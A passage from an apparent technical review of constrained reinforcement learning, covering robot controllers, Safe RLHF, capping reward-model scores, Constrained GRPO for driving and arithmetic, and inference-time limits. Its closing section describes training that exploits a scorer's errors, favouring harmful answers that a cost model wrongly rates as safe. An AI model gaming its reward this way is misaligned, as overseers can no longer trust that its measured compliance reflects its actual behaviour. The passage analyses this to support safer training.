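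The researchers kept three reward terms, for following the commanded velocity, saving torque and moving smoothly, and replaced the rest with more than ten constraints. Some constraints limit how often an event may happen, such as a joint leaving its permitted range or the body touching the ground. Others limit an average, such as the speed at which a foot slides while in contact. When the researchers moved to a new robot, they retuned only the weight on torque, starting from a value scaled to the robot's mass. The engineer still has to choose a limit for each constraint, but can take the permitted ranges for joint angles, speeds and torques from the manufacturer's description of the robot.

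Their training method adds a term to the objective for each constraint:

$$J_R(\pi) + \frac{1}{t}\sum_k \log\big(d_k - J_{C_k}(\pi)\big)$$

The logarithm falls without bound as a cost approaches its limit, which creates a barrier that a larger $t$ makes steeper. The logarithm is undefined for a policy that is already over a limit, as an untrained policy nearly always is. The researchers therefore replace each limit with a temporary one slightly above the current cost, $\max(d_k,\ J_{C_k} + \alpha d_k)$. With a limit of 10 and $\alpha = 0.1$, a cost of 50 gives a temporary limit of 51. The temporary limit then falls with the cost until it reaches 10.

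Kim and colleagues trained controllers for six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot, and report robust walking over difficult terrain in simulation and in the real world. This is good evidence that constraints can replace most of the reward terms, but weaker evidence that the robots stay within their limits. The constraints apply to a "teacher" network that receives information available only in the simulator, such as the exact friction of the ground. The robot is controlled by a second "student" network, which learns to imitate the teacher from ordinary sensor readings. The student is trained without constraints, so any error in its imitation can lead the robot to breach a limit.

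*CaT* (2024), short for "constraints as terminations", gives the agent a chance of losing all its future rewards each time it violates a constraint during training. The expected penalty is therefore proportional to the rewards the agent could still earn. The method uses neither Lagrange multipliers nor barrier functions, and it needs only small changes to standard algorithms such as PPO. Solo-12, a real four-legged robot trained this way, climbed stairs, slopes and high obstacles.

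Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints as Rewards*, went furthest and removed the reward altogether. Their robot, Tachyon 3, has six telescopic legs with wheels and must stand up from whatever pose it starts in. The task consists only of constraints:

- At the end, each hip must be within 0.001 radians of its target angle and each knee within a millimetre of its target position, which makes 12 constraints.
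- The robot must not fall over.
- Its body must not touch the floor.
- No hip may turn faster than 2 radians per second.
- The body must finish almost exactly level.

The multipliers then supply all the weights. Training raised the weight on levelness at first and lowered it once the robot had learned to finish level. The method is designed only to find a feasible policy and does not rank feasible policies, which suits a task such as standing up. Ishihara and colleagues accept that it would not suit a task such as walking as fast as possible.

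They compared the method with five hand-written rewards, none of which got the robot upright. Each reward combined a formula for the pose with a penalty of 1 for falling. They describe no systematic search over the weights and do not claim that no reward could work. The choice of learning algorithm also mattered, since PPO with multipliers and *CaT* both failed on the same constraints, while two methods that reuse stored experience succeeded.

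In simulation, the finished policy met some of its limits and narrowly missed others. Over ten runs, the fastest hip movement averaged 1.67 radians per second, within the limit of 2. Without that constraint, it had averaged 8.9. The final tilt averaged 0.057 degrees, about a tenth of its limit. The body was in contact with the floor 0.6% of the time, although the limit was zero.

Ishihara and colleagues then ran the policy on the real robot without further training. The robot stood up from all 19 starting poses they tried, nine of them chosen to be difficult. They report no measurements of hip speed, floor contact or tilt from these trials, so the trials show that the robot can stand up but not whether it stayed within the limits. With 19 successes in a row, the rate of failure to stand up could still be almost 15% at 95% confidence, and that bound holds only if the poses are typical of those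 the robot will meet.

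## Evidence from language models and vision-language models

Developers train a second model to judge a language model's answers, because no sensor can detect harm in them the way one can measure a robot's joint speed. Constrained training then sets a limit on the second model's scores. In an early experiment, a training programme built around such a limit cut the share of answers that people labelled harmful from 53% to 2%. Later results have been more mixed. Models that met their limits in training have often failed to meet them in tests, and even a model that meets its limit can give harmful answers if the scores are inaccurate.

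### How a judgement becomes a cost

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. In the terms of reinforcement learning, the state is the text so far and each action adds a token. The usual method of training on human preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which has three stages:

1. The model learns to imitate good example answers.
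2. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer.
3. Reinforcement learning trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model of stage 1.

If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores $R_A$ and $R_B$, its predicted preference is

$$\Pr(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

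If answer A scores 2 points higher than answer B, there is an 88% chance that people prefer A. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing. This works for a reward, but a limit needs a scale with a fixed zero. If a model learned only to rank answers by harm, a rule such as "harm score of at most 3" would have no meaning.

### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, fixed the zero by collecting a second kind of label. Crowdworkers ranked pairs of answers by harm, and also marked each answer as safe or harmful after checking 14 categories. The cost model learned from both, so that a cost $C$ also predicts the label:

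$$\Pr(\text{harmful}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-C}}$$

A positive cost means an answer is probably harmful, and a negative cost means it is probably safe. A separate reward model learned only from rankings of helpfulness. Having crowdworkers judge helpfulness and safety separately also made their labels more consistent. They agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, but only 62% when they had to give one overall preference.

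Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this, so they limited the average cost instead, with an adjustable safety margin, and trained with a standard Lagrange multiplier.

Safe RLHF fine-tuned Alpaca-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, in three rounds. Before the second and third rounds, researchers searched for prompts that still drew harmful answers and added them to the training data. Human labellers judged 53.08% of the original model's answers to the test prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. In human comparisons, the final model's Elo rating was 364 points higher than the original's for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. These gains correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons with the original model.

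Every round also brought new prompts, new labels and retrained judges, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the limit. Dai and colleagues isolated its effect better by comparing the multiplier with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less sacrificed safety, and weights of 5 or more sacrificed helpfulness. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the two better but still did worse than the multiplier, as judged by GPT-4. The comparison included no weight between 2 and 5, so it is moderate evidence that a multiplier beats the best fixed weight and better evidence that it avoids the need to search for one.

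*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extended the method to vision-language models, which take images as well as text, and reported the best balance of helpfulness and safety among the methods it compared.

### Capping a score before it misleads

Limits can also keep training from over-optimizing an imperfect reward. A reward model only approximates what people want, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) studied what happens when training pushes its score too far, using a fixed "gold-standard" model in place of human judges. Past a certain point, the reward model's score can rise while the gold-standard score falls. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), common signs of this overoptimization in early chat models included stock phrases such as "As an AI language model".

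In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) call the turning point a proxy point and use it as a limit. In their best version, the model's main objective is to stay close to the original model, and the constraints require each score to equal its proxy point. Because these constraints are equalities, each multiplier can be positive or negative, so it can push a score up when the score is too low and down when it is too high.

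They tested this on GPT-2, a small, early language model, which had to continue everyday conversations. One score measured how closely the model's line matched the wording of the real next line, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of other automatic measures of quality and variety in place of human ratings. As either score increased, this average first rose and then fell. The best caps for the two scores together differed from the best cap for each alone, because the scores are correlated.

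Two of the constrained versions ended with better quality than a weighted sum. The comparison was fair in tuning effort, since Moskovitz and colleagues used ten training runs to choose the fixed weights and ten to find the caps. Raising or lowering the caps by 10% made the results worse. When training ran three times as long as planned, the constrained model's quality also held up better, because fixed weights suit only the training length they were tuned for.

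The method needs at least occasional access to true quality to find the caps. Moskovitz and colleagues made the search more efficient by doing it within a single run, but they caution that the range of possible caps was small and the search may have started near good values. A later study, *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), used the capping method as a baseline with one learned reward and chose the most cautious of several estimated caps. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) rewards each answer with the estimated probability that people would prefer it to a reference answer. This reward can never exceed 1, and the method uses no caps or multipliers.

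### When one multiplier disturbs the others

PPO, which both early studies used, needs a second network to estimate future returns, and this network can be as large as the language model itself. Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, avoids the expense by comparing answers with one another. For each prompt, the model writes a group of $G$ answers. The training signal for answer $i$, called its advantage, is the distance of its reward from the group's mean, measured in standard deviations:

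$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely.

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, added limits to GRPO. They describe hand-set, fixed weights as common practice in fine-tuning large models, and replace them with indicator costs and multipliers. The obvious way to do this is to combine everything first, as $S = \lambda_R R - \sum_k \lambda_k C_k$, and then normalise $S$ within the group. They prove that each signal then acts with an effective weight of

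$$\tilde\lambda_k = \lambda_k\,\frac{\sigma_k}{\sigma_S}$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of that signal within the group and $\sigma_S$ that of the combined total. Every multiplier affects $\sigma_S$, so changing one of them changes the effective weight of every signal.

Suppose a driving model proposes four plans for the same scene.

| Plan | Progress | Leaves the road | Collides |
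|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |

The standard deviation is 0.1 for progress and 0.5 for each cost. If the weight on progress is 1 and both cost multipliers are 0.2, the standard deviation of the total is 0.17. If the model then leaves the road too often and training raises the multiplier on that cost to 1, the standard deviation of the total grows to 0.52.

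| Signal | Chosen weight | Effective weight if combined first | Effective weight if normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 1 → 1 | 0.58 → 0.19 | 1 → 1 |
| Leaving the road | 0.2 → 1 | 0.58 → 0.96 | 0.2 → 1 |
| Collision | 0.2 → 0.2 | 0.58 → 0.19 | 0.2 → 0.2 |

If training combines the signals first, a fivefold increase in the multiplier for leaving the road raises the pressure against leaving the road by only two-thirds. It also reduces the pressure against collisions by two-thirds, even though the collision multiplier is unchanged.

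In the extreme case, all the plans in a group make equal progress and differ in only one cost. The total is then $-\lambda C$ plus a constant, and its standard deviation is $\lambda\sigma_C$. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the multiplier, so a multiplier of 0.01 has the same effect as a multiplier of 1. Girgis and colleagues saw something like this in a small grid world with lava, where even a fixed weight of 0.01 on lava almost eliminated contact with it. *Safety as a Budget* (2026) reports the same cancellation in vision-language models trained against harmful answers. *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives an algorithm called Safety-GRPO, whose reward consists only of costs times their multipliers. The multiplier would therefore cancel there too if there is only one cost and training normalises in the usual way.

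To fix this, Girgis and colleagues normalise the reward and each cost separately before combining them, as in the last column. They also keep the sum of the multipliers fixed, as Roy and colleagues did, so raising one still reduces the weight on the rest, but the normalisation adds no further interference. In the grid world, with limits of 1% on lava and on a low battery, combining before normalising drove both costs almost to zero early in training. With separate normalisation, the agent used its allowance, and training varied less from run to run.

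Separate normalisation no longer follows the original Lagrangian exactly, as Girgis and colleagues acknowledge. If 8 of 16 plans collide, each colliding plan gets a normalised cost of 1. If only one collides, its normalised cost is $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9. The method therefore penalises a rare breach more heavily than a common one at the same multiplier. This may be desirable for a safety rule, but the theorems about multipliers do not cover it.

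### Driving

Girgis and colleagues tested the method on NAVSIM-v2, a driving benchmark built from real traffic scenes. Their 3-billion-parameter vision-language model outputs a four-second driving plan as text. They first trained it to imitate human driving. They then used constrained training, which rewarded progress, comfort, lane keeping and distance from other cars, and required 99% compliance with each of three rules: cause no collisions, stay in the drivable area and drive in the right direction.

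The benchmark's overall score is a weighted average of the driving qualities, multiplied by pass-or-fail marks for the rules, including one on traffic lights. A single breach reduces the score for that scene to zero, unless the human driver committed the same breach. The first test stage has 450 real scenes, and the second has 5,462 synthetic scenes in which the car starts out of position and has to recover.

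| Training | No collision | Drivable area | Progress | Overall, stage 1 | Overall, stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.953 | 0.789 | 0.836 | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| Fixed weights, worst of four | 0.891 | 0.625 | 0.968 | 0.445 | 0.347 |
| Fixed weights, best of four | 0.932 | 0.765 | 0.890 | 0.623 | 0.385 |
| Overall score as the reward | 0.897 | 0.800 | 0.944 | 0.612 | 0.381 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.986 | 0.891 | 0.721 | 0.737 | 0.536 |
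| Constrained GRPO, combined first | 0.955 | 0.887 | 0.868 | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Constrained GRPO, normalised first | 0.957 | 0.928 | 0.796 | 0.774 | 0.516 |

The first three columns of figures are for stage 1, where Constrained GRPO had the best overall score. Nearly all of the improvement came from staying on the road. Progress fell, and the collision score rose by only 0.004, or about two scenes in 450, which could easily be chance.

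In stage 1, most of the gain over imitation came from using limits, since the version that combines the signals before normalising them already reached 0.743. Normalising first mattered more in stage 2, where the version that combines first scored slightly worse than imitation alone.

The model missed its targets on both rules in the table. In stage 1 it collided in 4.3% of scenes and left the drivable area in 7.2%, when the limit for each was 1%. In stage 2 its scores fell to 0.853 for collisions and 0.830 for staying in the drivable area, so it broke each rule in roughly one scene in six or seven. PPO-Lagrangian, which combines PPO with ordinary multipliers, came closest to the collision target, scoring 0.986 in stage 1 and 0.895 in stage 2. It also had a better overall score than the model in stage 2, but it made the least progress and needed a second network of 3 billion parameters.

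Every set of fixed weights made the model worse than imitation alone, because the model gained progress by breaking more rules. Girgis and colleagues tried only two sets, one equal and one that put 80% of the weight on the drivable area, each with both ways of normalising, so this is weak evidence about how well the best fixed weights would do. Using the overall score as the reward also failed. They attribute this to the multiplication in the score, because a plan with one breach scores zero however good or bad the rest is, which leaves the model little to learn from.

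### Arithmetic

Girgis and colleagues also used the same method to train language models on GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems. The reward favoured short answers, and the limits required a minimum rate of correct answers and 99% compliance with two format rules. The minimum for correct answers is there to stop the model from shortening its answers at the expense of getting them right, not to suggest that 95% accuracy is good enough. They set lower minimums for smaller models, because a target that a model can't reach could stall training on everything else.

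| Parameters | Minimum correct | Constrained GRPO | Combined first | GDPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 75% | 71.2% | 64.0% | 62.9% | 60.4% |
| 3 billion | 90% | 80.2% | 75.1% | 77.0% | 64.2% |
| 7 billion | 95% | 88.7% | 73.1% | 76.8% | 89.1% |

GDPO also normalises each signal separately but has no learned multipliers. At the largest model size, its answers were about half as long as those from constrained GRPO (127 tokens against 257), but far more of them were wrong. PPO-Lagrangian was slightly more accurate at that size, with longer answers.

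All the models met their limits on the training problems. On new problems, constrained GRPO fell 4 to 10 percentage points short of the required accuracy. A possible remedy is to adjust the multipliers based on problems that are not used to update the model.

### Robots that practise in generated video

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Training one by trial and error on a real arm would break things, so *SafeDojo* (2026) trains the model inside a video generator that predicts the camera images that would follow each movement. One network estimates from the predicted frames whether the task is succeeding, and another estimates the probability of hitting an obstacle at each step. The cost of an attempt is the average of its 16 highest collision probabilities, with a limit of 0.2. *SafeDojo* normalises reward and cost separately, following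 Girgis and colleagues.

In simulated tasks with obstacles placed as in training, the arm finished without a collision in 53.25% of episodes, compared with 39.00% for the base model and 45.00% for SafeVLA, an earlier constrained method. With obstacles in new places, its rate was about the same as SafeVLA's (49.62% against 49.50%). A real arm completed 70% of its trials safely across five tasks, the highest rate of the methods tested, though there were few trials.

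It is less clear how much the limit contributed. On one task, the rate of safe success was 38% when the multiplier started at 0.1, 58% at 0.2, 48% at 0.3 and 26% at 0.6. Training has only 20 to 100 updates, and the multiplier's step size is 0.05. When the cost is 0.1 below its limit, each update lowers the multiplier by 0.005, so 20 updates lower it by only 0.1. The multiplier then behaves much like a fixed weight, and the designer has to tune its starting value in the same way. Switching off its updates lowered the rate of safe success only from 48% to 46%.

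The finished model's average predicted cost was 0.101, about half the limit. *SafeDojo* states that this does not show that the model complies in deployment, and the test results support this. With obstacles placed as in training, the arm finished 64.50% of its tasks but only 53.25% without a collision, so it collided in at least 11% of episodes.

### Applying the limit when the model answers

Retraining a model whenever its safety requirement changes is expensive. Lagrangian Reward Augmentation, or LARA, leaves the model as it is and applies the limit to its choice of answers. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, start from the objective of Safe RLHF with a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for departing from the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For a given multiplier, the best policy has a simple form:

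$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda\,c(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a complete answer, $r$ its reward and $c$ its cost. Since there is exactly one best policy for every multiplier, the ties that defeat fixed weights in the two-action problem cannot occur. A fixed multiplier can therefore meet the limit exactly, and the remaining task is to find it:

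1. The model writes several answers to each of a small set of prompts, and the reward and cost models score them.
2. For a trial value of $\lambda$, the formula gives each answer a weight, and these weights give the average cost that the policy would have.
3. If the average cost is above the limit, $\lambda$ goes up, otherwise down. The cost never rises as $\lambda$ grows, so repeated halving of the interval finds the right value quickly.

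At inference, the model writes several answers to each prompt and returns the one with the highest $r - \lambda c$. Suppose one answer has a reward $r$ of 3 and a cost $c$ of 4, and another has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. Without a limit on cost, the user gets the first answer. With $\lambda = 0.6$, the value Chittepu and colleagues found for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the first scores 0.6 and the second 1.6, so the user gets the second.

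On the learned scores, the limit was exceeded with multipliers smaller than the calibrated one, while larger multipliers met it but sacrificed more helpfulness than necessary. Choosing among complete answers with the calibrated multiplier gave the best balance of any method that leaves the model unchanged, though Safe RLHF, which retrains the model, did better. Methods that steer the model token by token can use the same multiplier only as a heuristic, because the formula applies to whole answers.

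A second judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave a less encouraging result, rating the chosen answers about equally helpful and equally harmless whether the multiplier was zero, calibrated or too high. Chittepu and colleagues argue that this judge merges the two qualities. Its ratings of them had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned scores. That is plausible, but the learned models may also share blind spots. The reward and cost models that chose the answers were trained on *BeaverTails* (2023), a collection of harm labels, and the models that graded those answers came from Safe RLHF, whose team overlaps with the one behind *BeaverTails*. Because their training was similar, part of the improvement could exist only in their scores. Human ratings would settle the question.

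### What the limit holds down

In most of this work, the limit applies to a learned score averaged over a set of prompts. Critics can object both to using a learned score and to averaging it.

The score can be wrong to begin with. The cost model in Safe RLHF distinguished safe answers from harmful ones with 96% accuracy in the first round and about 85% in the next two. Dai and colleagues needed human labellers to confirm that only 2% of answers were harmful, because a model that misclassifies one answer in seven cannot confirm a rate that low.

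*Safety as a Budget* shows that a scorer's bias can determine the multiplier almost regardless of the limit. Suppose the limit is 5% and the scorer overstates the rate of harm by 3 percentage points. Training then pushes the true rate down to 2%, which makes the model somewhat less helpful. If the scorer overstates the rate by 6 points, the measured rate stays above the limit even when no answer is harmful, and the multiplier keeps growing. If it understates the rate by 6 points, a model with 8% harmful answers appears to comply, and the multiplier falls to zero. The paper proposes labelling a few hundred training answers and fitting a curve that converts raw scores into actual frequencies of harm. Together with a multiplier that normalisation can't cancel, this reduced harmful answers to new prompts from 8.9% under standard GRPO to 4.8%, with an improvement in every run. However, the same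 language model supplied the labels for both the curve and the test, so the test would not reveal any bias in those labels.

Training can also exploit a scorer's errors, as the delivery robot could with shaded grass. When the scorer is a cost model, training favours harmful answers that the model wrongly scores as safe. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), strong optimisation can make such exploitation systematic even when the flaws are small. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends testing the finished system with fresh human judgements and adversarial prompts. Dai and colleagues did some of this between rounds of training. Rules that a program can check, such as the format of an answer, largely avoid the exploitation of scoring errors.

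A limit on the average cost can still allow many harmful answers. In Safe RLHF, safe answers have negative costs, which can offset the positive costs of harmful ones. If safe answers score −2 and harmful ones 6, a quarter of the answers can be harmful before the average rises above zero. An indicator cost, which is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, prevents this offsetting, but the average still depends on the mix of prompts. If 95% of the training prompts are harmless requests that never draw a harmful answer, an overall limit of 1% permits harmful answers to 20% of the rest. People who want harmful answers will send as many of those prompts as they like. A separate limit for dangerous prompts would help.

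Several newer methods replace the average. Chittepu and colleagues describe two of their earlier methods, HC-RLHF (2025), which requires high statistical confidence that a model is safe, and RAD (2026), which constrains the whole distribution of costs. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) applies chance constraints to language model fine-tuning. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) sets a limit on each training example in supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates given answers. It adds a penalty term to the Lagrangian, which reduced the violation among the worst 5% of test examples from 3.54 to 2.50, still well over their individual limits. Dai and colleagues recommend adding checks before and after the model answers, which would work like the safety filters on robots.
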